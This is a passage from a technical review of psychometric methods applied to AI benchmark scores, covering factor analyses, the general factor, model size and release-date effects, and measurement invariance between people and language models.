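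By contrast, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concludes that 12 AI models are enough for stable estimates of difficulty, based on diagnostics run before and after fitting the statistical model. The authors chose one AI model from each band of overall capability and a few extra from the top and bottom. But in a Rasch model with no missing answers, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many AI models solved it, so 12 of them can produce at most 13 different values. That may be enough to sort items into easy, medium and hard, but it is very little information for estimating which of several skills each item needs.

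With many models, difficulty estimates can be extremely consistent. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyses 1,000 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Difficulties estimated separately from two random groups of 500 models correlated at 0.992. However, the 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of model family and size, so a random split puts closely related models in both groups. The correlation is good evidence that another 500 models from the same families would give the same difficulties, but much weaker evidence that a family trained differently would.

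Bulut followed the advice to simulate, using artificial leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds. Depending on the condition, 30% or 60% of the 90 model-scaffold pairs had a run, which left only 27 or 54 test-takers. The estimated difficulties still correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, because Bulut's formula has no discrimination parameter to estimate and the artificial abilities followed the bell curves that the fitted model assumes.

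The scaffold effects were much harder to recover. When scaffolds differed little and pair-specific effects were large, the correlation between estimated and true scaffold effects dropped to 0.57. Running more of the possible pairs improved the estimates, but increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 500 helped little.

A simulation of this kind can show that an analyst has too few models, or too few combinations of model and scaffold, to estimate what they want, but it can't show that the skill map is correct. If analysts generate artificial answers from a fitted model that omits accounting, those answers don't depend on accounting, so estimation with the same wrong map can still recover every parameter correctly.

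## Factor analyses of benchmark results: how many skills appear

Exploratory factor analysis doesn't need a skill map. The analyst decides how many factors are needed to explain the correlations between tests, then reads the tests to work out what the factors might be. Researchers have applied this method to several tables of AI benchmark scores, and their counts range from one factor to eight.

### Choosing a number and a name

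Suppose an analyst has AI models' scores on four finance benchmarks, two that test calculation and two that test accounting. Benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.8, and benchmarks of different kinds at 0.3. The analyst standardises the scores and looks for the weighted sum that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum weights all four benchmarks equally. The analyst then looks for the sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, which is the calculation scores minus the accounting scores.

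The variances of these sums are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which in this example are 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. These eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests, so the equal mix accounts for 2.4/4, or 60%, of the total variance.

There are several rules for deciding how many factors to keep:

- Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor ought to account for more variance than a single test does. It would keep two here.
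- The scree test plots the eigenvalues in order and looks for the point where they level off.
- Parallel analysis allows for chance. Even unrelated tests correlate a little in a small sample, so the analyst generates many random tables of the same shape and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue beats, say, 95% of the random ones in the same position.
- Fit indices compare the observed correlations with those that a given number of factors implies. Analysts usually want a comparative fit index (CFI) above about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) below about 0.06, where 0 is perfect. The Hull method looks for the point at which further factors stop improving the fit by much.

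The number of factors can change while the AI models stay the same, so it isn't the number of skills they have. If benchmarks of different kinds correlated at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the eigenvalues would be 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and Kaiser's rule would keep only one factor, even though the benchmarks still form two clusters. Adding a third benchmark of each kind, with the same correlations, would raise the second eigenvalue to 1.1 and bring the second factor back.

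After choosing the number of factors, the analyst rotates them so that, as far as possible, each test loads mainly on one factor. Some rotations keep the factors uncorrelated, while others let them correlate. The analyst then names each factor after what its highest-loading tests seem to have in common. The data don't determine which rotation to use, as in the earlier finance example, so they don't fully determine the names either.

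### The early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to count the abilities of language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analyzed results from 29 language models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks from the HELM benchmark suite. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method indicated three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance.

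To name the factors, one of the researchers had labelled each task with the main ability it tests. Summaries and questions about a passage loaded on a factor the researchers called comprehension, next-word prediction on one they called language modelling, and school mathematics and pattern puzzles on a third they called reasoning. However, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and which the researcher had labelled domain knowledge, had the highest loading on reasoning, at 1.03. Recognising toxic comments, labelled comprehension, loaded on reasoning at 0.83, while two deductive puzzles loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that such interpretations are somewhat subjective.

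The fit was poor (CFI = 0.70, RMSEA = 0.26), which they attributed to the small sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with few cases, and it grouped the tasks in much the same way.

But the published factor scores show that two of the factors depend heavily on a few models. Two versions of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, have reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11. The next highest is 1.04, and most models are between −0.6 and 0. Squaring the scores shows that these two closely related models account for 78% of the variance in "reasoning". A single small InstructGPT model accounts for 56% of the variance in "language modelling". The reasoning factor could almost as well be described as a measure of whatever the two largest InstructGPT models were unusually good at. The Bayesian analysis can't fix this problem because it used the same 29 models.

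Studies with larger samples soon found a simpler structure. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on twelve tests. The tests had an average correlation of 0.73 and shared a general factor, according to Zhu (2026) in *One Capability or Many?*. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, and found one across eight Danish-language tasks as varied as citizenship questions, news summaries and labelling the mood of tweets.

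### Eight factors in 2025

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reported eight skills in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 language models on 44 tasks and used principal axis factoring, which models only the variance that tasks share. To choose the number of factors, they combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors account for 85% of the variance. They then used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to generate names for the factors from summaries of the highest-loading tasks.

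Some of the eight factors are much better supported as skills than others. The "general language understanding" factor has nine tasks with loadings of 0.78 or more, while the highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, for the toxic-comments task. Squaring a loading gives the share of a task's variance that an uncorrelated factor explains, so "social and ethical judgment" explains about 14% of the variance in that task and less in the other tasks with positive loadings.

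Kaiser's rule is also a weak filter for a table of this shape. In random data with 60 rows and 44 columns, well over a dozen eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the largest would be around 3. The 85% requirement doesn't help, because it doesn't compare a factor with chance. Maimon and colleagues checked stability by removing a random 30% of the AI models, and the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. But the 60 models came from 24 families, so most of the removed models probably had close relatives among those that remained.

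In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found that school mathematics, TruthfulQA, a test of social bias and MMLU (a 57-subject exam) all loaded most heavily on a reasoning factor. In 2025, Maimon and colleagues placed the bias test and MMLU on "entailment and bias" and a generative version of TruthfulQA on "truthful instruction generation", while school mathematics was divided between "domain knowledge" and "precision". Summarising and reading tasks stayed together in both studies. This is some evidence for a recurring factor related to reading documents, but there is little evidence for a recurring reasoning factor.

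### One large factor, with little agreement on the rest

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which resembles factor analysis but doesn't separate variance shared across tests from variance specific to one test. The data covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weights of similar size to all its leading benchmarks, from graduate-level science to coding. Under parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

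The author described that second component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision" and also bad at mathematics. A colleague said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Both descriptions fit, but only the first gives a reason to expect a high score from a new model that another company has trained mainly for agentic work.

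In Epoch AI's analysis, a general factor explains about half the variance, which is less than in other studies. This may be partly because the mix of benchmarks was unusually wide. The table also had many gaps, which it filled with estimates from similar models.

The correlations between benchmarks also suggest one large factor. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

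That gap suggests that the categories capture some structure in the results, but a rule for counting factors could easily miss it. If every pair of benchmarks had exactly the median correlation for its type, Kaiser's rule would keep a second factor only with at least eight benchmarks in each category. With four per category, the second eigenvalue would be only 0.65.

Two studies from 2026 use data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Zhu used twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total,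 well above the chance threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, and parallel analysis, Kaiser's rule and the scree test all gave one factor. The two studies agree closely, but they are hardly independent because their data come from the same leaderboard.

Zhu also extracted three factors, although no rule supported that number. After an adjustment for release date, the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work loaded between 0.50 and 1.01 on one of the factors, while the others averaged 0.32. Zhu then predicted scores on each of these four benchmarks from the other eleven. A linear method using three factors explained 81% of the variance in held-out scores, and one using a simple average explained 77%. With decision-tree methods, the average did better than the three factors.

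So there may be some structure beyond the first factor, even though the counting rules indicate only one. That structure isn't necessarily a separate skill for professional work, because the three factors also improved linear predictions of the other benchmarks.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | AI models | Tests | How they chose the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
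| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Parallel analysis | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis, Kaiser's rule, scree test | 1 |

The number of factors found depends partly on the rule used to count them. In Zhu's data, the first two eigenvalues together make up 87% of the total, so a rule requiring 85% would have kept two factors where every other rule kept one.

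The choice of tests affects the number of factors at least as much. The two studies with the most factors also had the most tests, including older tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. The language-modelling factor in Burnell and colleagues' study consists of three tasks that measure how well a model predicts the next word in ordinary text and one that tests its grammar. Haznitrama and colleagues selected ten benchmarks that are widely used to measure intelligence and real-world ability, which makes a single factor more likely.

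The estimation method also affects the results. When Maimon and colleagues repeated their analysis with principal components, the model rankings on matching dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73 with the originals. They prefer the factor version partly because its average skill score agreed better with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.28 for the principal-component version. However, a plain average of the raw task scores correlated at about 0.86, so the comparison doesn't show that extracting the eight factors improves agreement with human preferences.

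The percentages of variance also don't all measure the same thing. Haznitrama and colleagues' 75% is a share of total variance. Zhu gives 79% for the share of total variance and 74.5% for the share of *common* variance in the three-factor solution. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, that factor would have explained all of the common variance by definition. Holm and colleagues report that one principal component explains 75% of the variance in their Danish results, but their abstract gives 95% for one factor.

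All five studies in the table used whole-benchmark scores, and averaging over questions makes a general factor look much larger. Imagine ten benchmarks with 100 questions each. Results on two questions correlate at 0.12 if they come from the same benchmark and at 0.10 if they don't. The averages of two benchmarks then correlate at 0.78, because most of the noise in single answers cancels out. The same data give very different results at the two levels:

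| | Single questions | Benchmark averages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance for the first factor | 10% | 80% |
| Factors kept by Kaiser's rule | 10 | 1 |

In item-level data, ordinary correlations between right-or-wrong answers depend on how hard the items are, so a linear factor analysis can produce a factor that only separates easy items from hard ones. Multidimensional IRT largely avoids this problem. But item-level results can show patterns that averages hide, such as the leaning towards "sheep" or "wolf" in the animal puzzles described earlier.

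The range of AI models may be the most important difference. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 because of one shared ability. If we keep only models from the middle of the range, halving the spread of ability, the correlation drops to 0.40. Epoch AI mentions this as a limitation of its correlations. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which nearly any benchmark would rank in a similar order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more between benchmarks.

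In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026), Lexin Zhou and colleagues (the ADeLe Team) draw the stronger conclusion that factors hold only for the models and tests in the analysis. A factor describes differences between test-takers, so factor analysis won't find a skill that nearly every model of a generation has, or one that nearly every model lacks. Human abilities have a fairly stable structure, and psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse range of tests. By contrast, AI developers release new kinds of systems every few months, and the benchmarks are mostly whichever ones are popular.

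The argument about missing skills is mathematically correct, and it limits what factor analysis can forecast. A skill that no current model has can't appear in today's factors, however many benchmarks there are, even if the next generation of models acquires it.

Zhou and colleagues also think it is inconsistent to say both that language models have one to three capabilities and that their abilities are jagged, with surprising strengths and weaknesses. This argument is less convincing. Even if one factor explains 75% of the variance, a model's score on a typical benchmark will still differ from the factor's prediction by about half a standard deviation, which leaves plenty of room for jaggedness. They also have an alternative to promote, a set of 18 capabilities defined in advance.

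### Does a test reflect the same skills in people and machines?

Many evaluations give language models tests designed for people, or sort tasks by categories from human psychology. This raises the question of measurement invariance, which *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines formally. A test is invariant if

$$F(x\mid\theta,v)=F(x\mid\theta)$$

where $x$ is the set of answers, $\theta$ is the latent trait or skill and $v$ is the group a test-taker belongs to. In words, once we know someone's skill, knowing whether they are a person or a machine tells us nothing more about how they will answer. The physics students in the United States and Johannesburg, with their very different slip rates, show how badly this can appear to fail even between two groups of people.

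Suppose a person of average calculation ability, set at 0, scores 60 on a test, and each extra unit of ability adds 10 points. A language model with the same ability scores 75 because it never miscopies a figure. An analyst who applies the human formula will estimate the model's ability as 1.5 instead of 0. A fair comparison of group averages requires both groups to have the same loadings (points added per unit of ability) and the same intercepts (the score at ability 0). *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed for AI, recommends checking this by estimating the parameters separately in each group and testing whether they differ. Without such a check, it argues, an AI system's score on a human test can't be interpreted the way a human's can.

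Most of the direct comparisons involve personality questionnaires, which have no right answers and so provide only indirect evidence about skills. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that loadings estimated from language models' answers differed substantially from human ones. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three language models on two questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar traits in the models.

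More recent work suggests that the questionnaires may largely measure how models use the answer options. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-taking tests to 56 models. Between 81% and 90% of the variation across models came from a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question. In people, the share was 9% to 16%. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for 47.1% of the variance between 50 models across 45 questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that such a component is a trait.

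*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026) compares the factor structure of survey answers from people with that of answers from 37 language models assigned personas. The models tended to apply a persona in the same direction to every item, even items that people treat as measuring different things, which makes separate factors less distinct.

The study also found a flaw in Tucker's congruence coefficient, a common measure of how similar two factors are. The coefficient is the cosine similarity between two sets of loadings, so 1 means the same pattern. But when all the loadings are positive, it is high for nearly any two patterns. For example, human loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and machine loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a congruence of 0.97, although the order is reversed. On one questionnaire, 10 of the 37 models had a congruence no better than shuffled items would give, even where it was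 above the conventional threshold of 0.85. Benchmark loadings are also nearly all positive when there is a strong general factor, so claims that two benchmark analyses found the same factor need a similar check against shuffled items.

For tests with right answers, the clearest sign of trouble is that people and machines find different things hard. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests and gave them to ten language models. On pattern puzzles, people averaged 81% with pictures and only 43% to 44% with text, whereas the models generally did better with text. In a search task where participants must remember which boxes they have opened, people improved from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. Several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version even with the full record. The human groups had only 9 or 11 people for everything except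 the picture puzzles, but the reversal on the puzzles is large.

The same result appears in a milder form on ordinary school questions. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* compared 18 language models with students on multiple-choice items in reading, US history and economics. The models' responses correlated most strongly with the students' in reading, but the correlations were not very strong overall.

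Different difficulties don't necessarily mean different skills, since the same skills could underlie both sets of answers with different intercepts. *CogBattery* (2026) tests the skills more directly. It covers 54 models from 23 families on cognitive tasks designed for people, and parallel analysis retained two dimensions, the first of which explained 39% of the variance. If human categories applied to machines, a model's results on other tasks in the same category should help predict its score on a task. Adding those results reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, and about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well.

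In one comparison with 345 people on five tasks, the human data followed the expected grouping, with a contrast of 0.158, while the language models' contrast was −0.022. The interval for the difference ran from −0.102 to 0.371, so the data are compatible with no difference between people and models. This is no reliable evidence that the human categories carry over to language models, but it doesn't rule that out.

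## What the general factor reflects

Most of the leaderboard analyses found one large factor. A general factor only summarises correlations, and two skills can correlate strongly across a group of models without depending on a shared ability. The factor is therefore not necessarily a single ability that each model has more or less of.

Suppose a model's calculation and accounting skills each equal its size plus an independent amount of luck in training. Across all models, size has a variance of 4 and each kind of luck has a variance of 1. Each skill then has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. The first principal component would account for 90% of the variance. Among models of the same size, though, only luck varies, so the correlation is 0 and calculation scores wouldn't help predict which model is better at accounting.

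### Other ways to get a general factor

Release date can have the same effect as size. Newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, because developers improve their data, methods and hardware together.

Shared ancestry is a less obvious problem. Most entries on a public leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. For example, half of 1,000 entries might descend from base model X and half from base model Y, where X happens to be better at both calculation and accounting. If the gap between the base models contributes a variance of 1 to each skill, and the modifications add independent noise with a variance of 0.25, the skills correlate at 0.8. The usual formula for 1,000 independent models gives a confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.82. But the correlation depends on only two base models, and if X had been better at one skill and worse at the other, the correlation would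 have been −0.8.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this pseudo-replication, meaning that the analyst counts related models as if they were independent cases. It makes estimates look far too precise and pulls the factors towards whatever distinguishes the most-copied families. It explains less well why *all* the correlations are positive. With two base models and six unrelated tests, that would require one base to win on every test, which has a probability of 1 in 32.

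A shared test format can also produce a general factor. If every test is multiple choice, a model that is good at picking a letter in the required way scores higher on all of them. If two tests measure unrelated skills that each contribute a variance of 1, and skill with the format adds the same independent component to both scores, also with a variance of 1, the scores correlate at 0.5.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a general factor that only summarises test scores from one that causes them, and cites Thomson's 1916 argument, from the study of human intelligence, that overlap between tests is enough to produce the first kind. Suppose there are 100 tiny, independent skills and each test draws on a random 80 of them. Two tests will share about 64 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. All the tests will correlate with each other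 even though there is no general ability. Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of internet text, so many of them could easily pick up the same small skills.

### Taking out model size

Earlier studies had found a link between general factors and model size. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and reported, in the 2023 preprint of *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns noted that size explained a quarter of the variation in that factor, and that the "comprehension" factor of Burnell and colleagues correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kearns suspected that such factors were mostly stand-ins for size.

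To test this, Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models that the company Hugging Face runs. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's score to its number of parameters, then checked whether the parts of the scores that the curves didn't explain still correlated across tasks.

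Model size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the mean correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and the first component's share of the total variance fell from 62% to 49%. Size therefore accounts for part of the general factor, but a dominant factor remains after its effect is removed.

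This doesn't establish that the rest is ability, because the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale. Developers can also train a model of the same size on far more text. In the toy example, if half of the variance of 4 comes from parameters and half from training data, the skills correlate at 2/3 (0.67) among models with the same number of parameters, even though they still have only scale in common. A remaining correlation of 0.48 could therefore reflect a common ability, unmeasured scale, or both.

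Controlling for size can also remove part of a real general ability, if bigger models have more of it. A factor can correlate with size and still be real, just as children's reading ability is real even though it rises with age.

### Which change splits the factor

Kearns's main argument rests on a further analysis. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one factor that explained 72% of the common variance. Kearns then both added size as an influence on the factors and applied a logistic transformation to the scores, which allows for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship between skill and accuracy. The dominant factor split into two large ones, which explained 41% and 36%. Kearns concluded that including size had shown the general factor to be illusory.

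But the thesis also describes a version with the transformation and no size term:

| Version | Transformed scores | Size included | Largest factors' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformation only | Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Full model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The factor splits the same way without size, so the transformation causes the split. Kearns doesn't give the shares for the remaining combination, size without the transformation.

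The transformation stretches differences between scores near chance. On a two-option task, going from 51% to 60% correct counts for nearly as much as going from 60% to 90%. Most tasks have 250 questions, so a model that guesses every answer will often score three points above or below 50%. The new factors could therefore partly reflect differences among models that can't do the task at all, though nobody has checked this.

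The split also doesn't remove what the tasks have in common. The analysis lets factors correlate, and model size explains 38% of the variation in the first large factor and 55% in the second. Even if size were the only thing these two factors shared, they would correlate at nearly 0.5. An analyst who ran a second factor analysis on the factors themselves might well find a general factor.

The full model beat the version without size on measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. This shows that size helps to predict scores, which the S-shaped curves had already shown. But the version without size reproduced the correlations slightly better (CFI of 0.984 against 0.978).

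Kearns also tested how well the factors predict scores on a hidden task. Kearns estimated factors from the other 18 tasks, used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the hidden task to learn how it depended on those factors, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. Kearns compared these predictions with those of observational scaling laws, which use the principal components of other benchmark scores. Averaged over the 19 tasks, the mean squared error was 1.156 for Kearns's model and 1.473 for the principal components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637).

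One task, a puzzle about someone's daily schedule, accounts for about 70% of the gap. Without it, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns's test also treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same 19 tasks. A paired test on the published errors is more sensitive but still gives a p-value of about 0.18. Even a clear advantage would have been hard to attribute to size, because the two methods also differ in how they extract factors and in whether they transform the scores first.

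Using size alone gave an error of 3.561, about three times that of Kearns's model. An AI model's results on other tasks evidently contain a lot of information that its parameter count doesn't.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues used the same leaderboard as Kearns, so the two sets of results aren't independent. But they analysed answers to individual items from all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks. These cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science, hard mathematics, following instructions, puzzles set in long stories, and BIG-Bench Hard. Because the benchmarks have far too many items to analyse together, Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set from each one, fitted six competing structures to the answers of more than 4,000 models, and repeated this 400 times.

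One structure gives each benchmark its own factor, unrelated to the others. Another has a single general factor for all the benchmarks, and a third has benchmark factors that can correlate freely. The hierarchical structure explains the correlations between benchmark factors by a general factor above them. In the bifactor structure, each item depends directly on both the general factor and its benchmark's factor, and all factors are uncorrelated. The correlated bifactor structure is the same except that the benchmark factors can correlate.

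Hardy and colleagues judged each structure by how well it reproduced the correlations between items and predicted held-out answers. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. They also refitted the structures after randomly reassigning items to benchmarks without changing the number of items in each.

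| Structure | CFI, real benchmarks | CFI, shuffled items | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate benchmark factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

(These are averages over many item samples. Shuffling can't affect the single general factor, which ignores benchmarks.)

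Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which combines the best predictions with a reasonable fit, though its CFI is well below the usual 0.95 cutoff. The correlated bifactor structure fits best but predicts badly. Separate factors fit very poorly because they rule out any correlation between benchmarks, yet they predict about as well as the bifactor structure. If we already have a model's answers to other mathematics items, we don't need a general factor to predict its answer to the next one.

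Hardy and colleagues see the poor predictions of the flexible structures as a sign of overfitting, but it's hard to believe that overfitting is the full explanation. The hierarchical structure is a special case of correlated benchmark factors that derives the 15 correlations between six factors from six numbers instead of estimating each one. With data from thousands of models, nine extra parameters shouldn't reduce the AUC from 0.89 to 0.68. The median AUC for correlated benchmark factors was even lower, at 0.55, although the median absolute error was the same for both structures. Something may have gone wrong in some runs when the software estimated the correlated factors or computed the models' scores on them. A good CFI didn't guarantee good predictions here, but the reason could be technical.

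The results with shuffled items cast more doubt on naming skills after benchmarks. Adding benchmark factors to the general factor raised the CFI from 0.76 to 0.84. Adding factors for random groups of items raised it to 0.80, so nearly half of the improvement didn't depend on which benchmark an item came from. The correlated bifactor structure fitted better with shuffled items (0.87) than the ordinary bifactor structure did with items grouped by benchmark (0.84), so a higher CFI alone doesn't show that the six group factors are real skills.

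The real grouping contains some information, since every structure that uses benchmarks fit worse when the grouping was shuffled. But most of the benchmark factors in the bifactor structure were hard to measure. On held-out data, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the instruction-following factor, 0.62 for the mathematics factor, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four. With so few items per benchmark, a model's score on one of those four factors would be mostly noise.

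### What size does to each factor

Hardy and colleagues also regressed every factor on the logarithm of model size, controlling for how developers had tuned each model and which account had uploaded it. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 1.05-unit rise in the general factor. This slope barely changed between item samples, with a stability index of 0.97 (1 means perfectly stable). The factor specific to MMLU-Pro rose by 0.52 for the same increase in size. The slopes for the other five factors were between −0.08 and 0.13.

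The result for MMLU-Pro fits other evidence that factual knowledge depends especially heavily on model size. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), size explained 81% of the variance in how many facts models had memorised and about 50% of the variance in their linguistic competence. The slope for memorised facts was twice as steep. In Hardy and colleagues' data, by contrast, instruction following depended on tuning. Models with a chat template, the formatting used for training on conversations, scored 1.82 units higher on the instruction-following factor.

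A bifactor analysis assigns anything that raises scores on all six benchmarks together to the general factor. The regression would look much the same if size improved six unrelated skills separately by similar amounts, as in the toy example, so we can't conclude from it that size works by increasing one common ability.

The allowance for uploaders also corrects for only part of the pseudo-replication, because two people can upload modified copies of the same base model from different accounts, which the regression treats as unrelated. Ilić and Gignac addressed the problem more directly by removing redundant models, which reduced their sample from 3,862 to 591.

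All six structures also left some dependence between items unexplained. After allowing for the factors, items from different benchmarks were on the whole still more strongly related than the structures implied. Hardy and colleagues show how an unmodelled trait, such as a knack for the required answer format, would do this. If the trait has variance $\sigma^2$ and affects items $a$ and $b$ with strengths $b_a$ and $b_b$, it adds

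$$b_a\,b_b\,\sigma^2$$

to their covariance. With strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 and a variance of 1, that is 0.2, whatever the two items are about. Their statistics can locate pairs of items with extra covariance but can't identify its cause, which might equally be similar content. In human data, bifactor analyses are known to absorb such dependence into the general factor and exaggerate it. Nobody has studied whether the same happens with language models.

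### Whether the factor is fading

If the general factor came from how developers built models in a particular period, it might weaken when they changed their methods. Krakauer argues that this has happened. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 prominent models released between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to Gemini 3 Pro, but only 42% of the scores are available. The main analysis uses five benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science, for which 19 models have complete scores.

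The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. To remove the general improvement over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed what was left. The first component's share fell to 77%, still far above chance. Release date therefore inflates the general factor but does not explain all of it.

Krakauer then analysed each period separately:

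| Period | Four benchmarks (models) | Five benchmarks (models) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8) | 92% (7) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7) | 77% (7) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4) | |

On this reading, the factor peaked when every laboratory was training larger versions of the same design, then weakened as laboratories began to specialise in reasoning or coding. But the samples are tiny. Krakauer's permutation test shows that with seven models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component explains at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. With four models it would do so more often, so the last figure could reflect a weaker general factor or none. The drop from 92% to 77% could easily be chance too, because with only seven models, a correlation of 0.8 between two benchmarks has a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.97.

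Even if the decline is real, it does not necessarily mean that models have specialised. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods. As models approach the maximum score, the range of scores narrows, which lowers the correlations. Newer and larger samples, such as that of Haznitrama and colleagues, show no sign of a collapse.

Krakauer also reports that after removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and takes this as evidence that models trade abilities off against each other. However, removing the first component makes negative correlations almost inevitable, even if no trade-offs exist. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. The remainders then sum to about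 zero for every model, and five quantities that have equal variance and sum to zero have a mean correlation of exactly −0.25.

Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59 after the removal, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53. These correlations may indicate two narrower groups of skills, but the first fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next.

### Forecasts for a model built differently

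Suppose a company releases an average-sized model trained with a new method. The model scores 4 points above average on calculation, on the scale of the toy example, and an analyst wants to forecast its accounting skill. Across existing models, each extra point in calculation goes with 0.8 points in accounting, so a forecast from the pooled data would be 3.2 points above average.

The forecast holds if a common ability produced that correlation and the two tests depend on that ability in the new model as they did in the old ones. If size produced the correlation, the forecast should be 0, because the new model is no larger than average. Its calculation score must then come from something other than size, which gives no reason to expect a good accounting score. The distinction matters most for small, intensively trained models, which score well for their size.

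A forecast of accounting performance based on release date hardly depends on the calculation score. A new model should do well at accounting because new models generally do. This works as long as developers keep improving all skills together, but it would fail for a model whose developer had worked on calculation and neglected the rest.

Under Thomson's explanation, the forecast depends on whether the new training method teaches the same mixture of small skills. A model trained mainly on code and mathematics might have most of the skills behind calculation but few of those behind accounting. If the correlation comes from the multiple-choice format, it could still help forecast another multiple-choice test, but it would be useless for the lease review, which offers no answer options.

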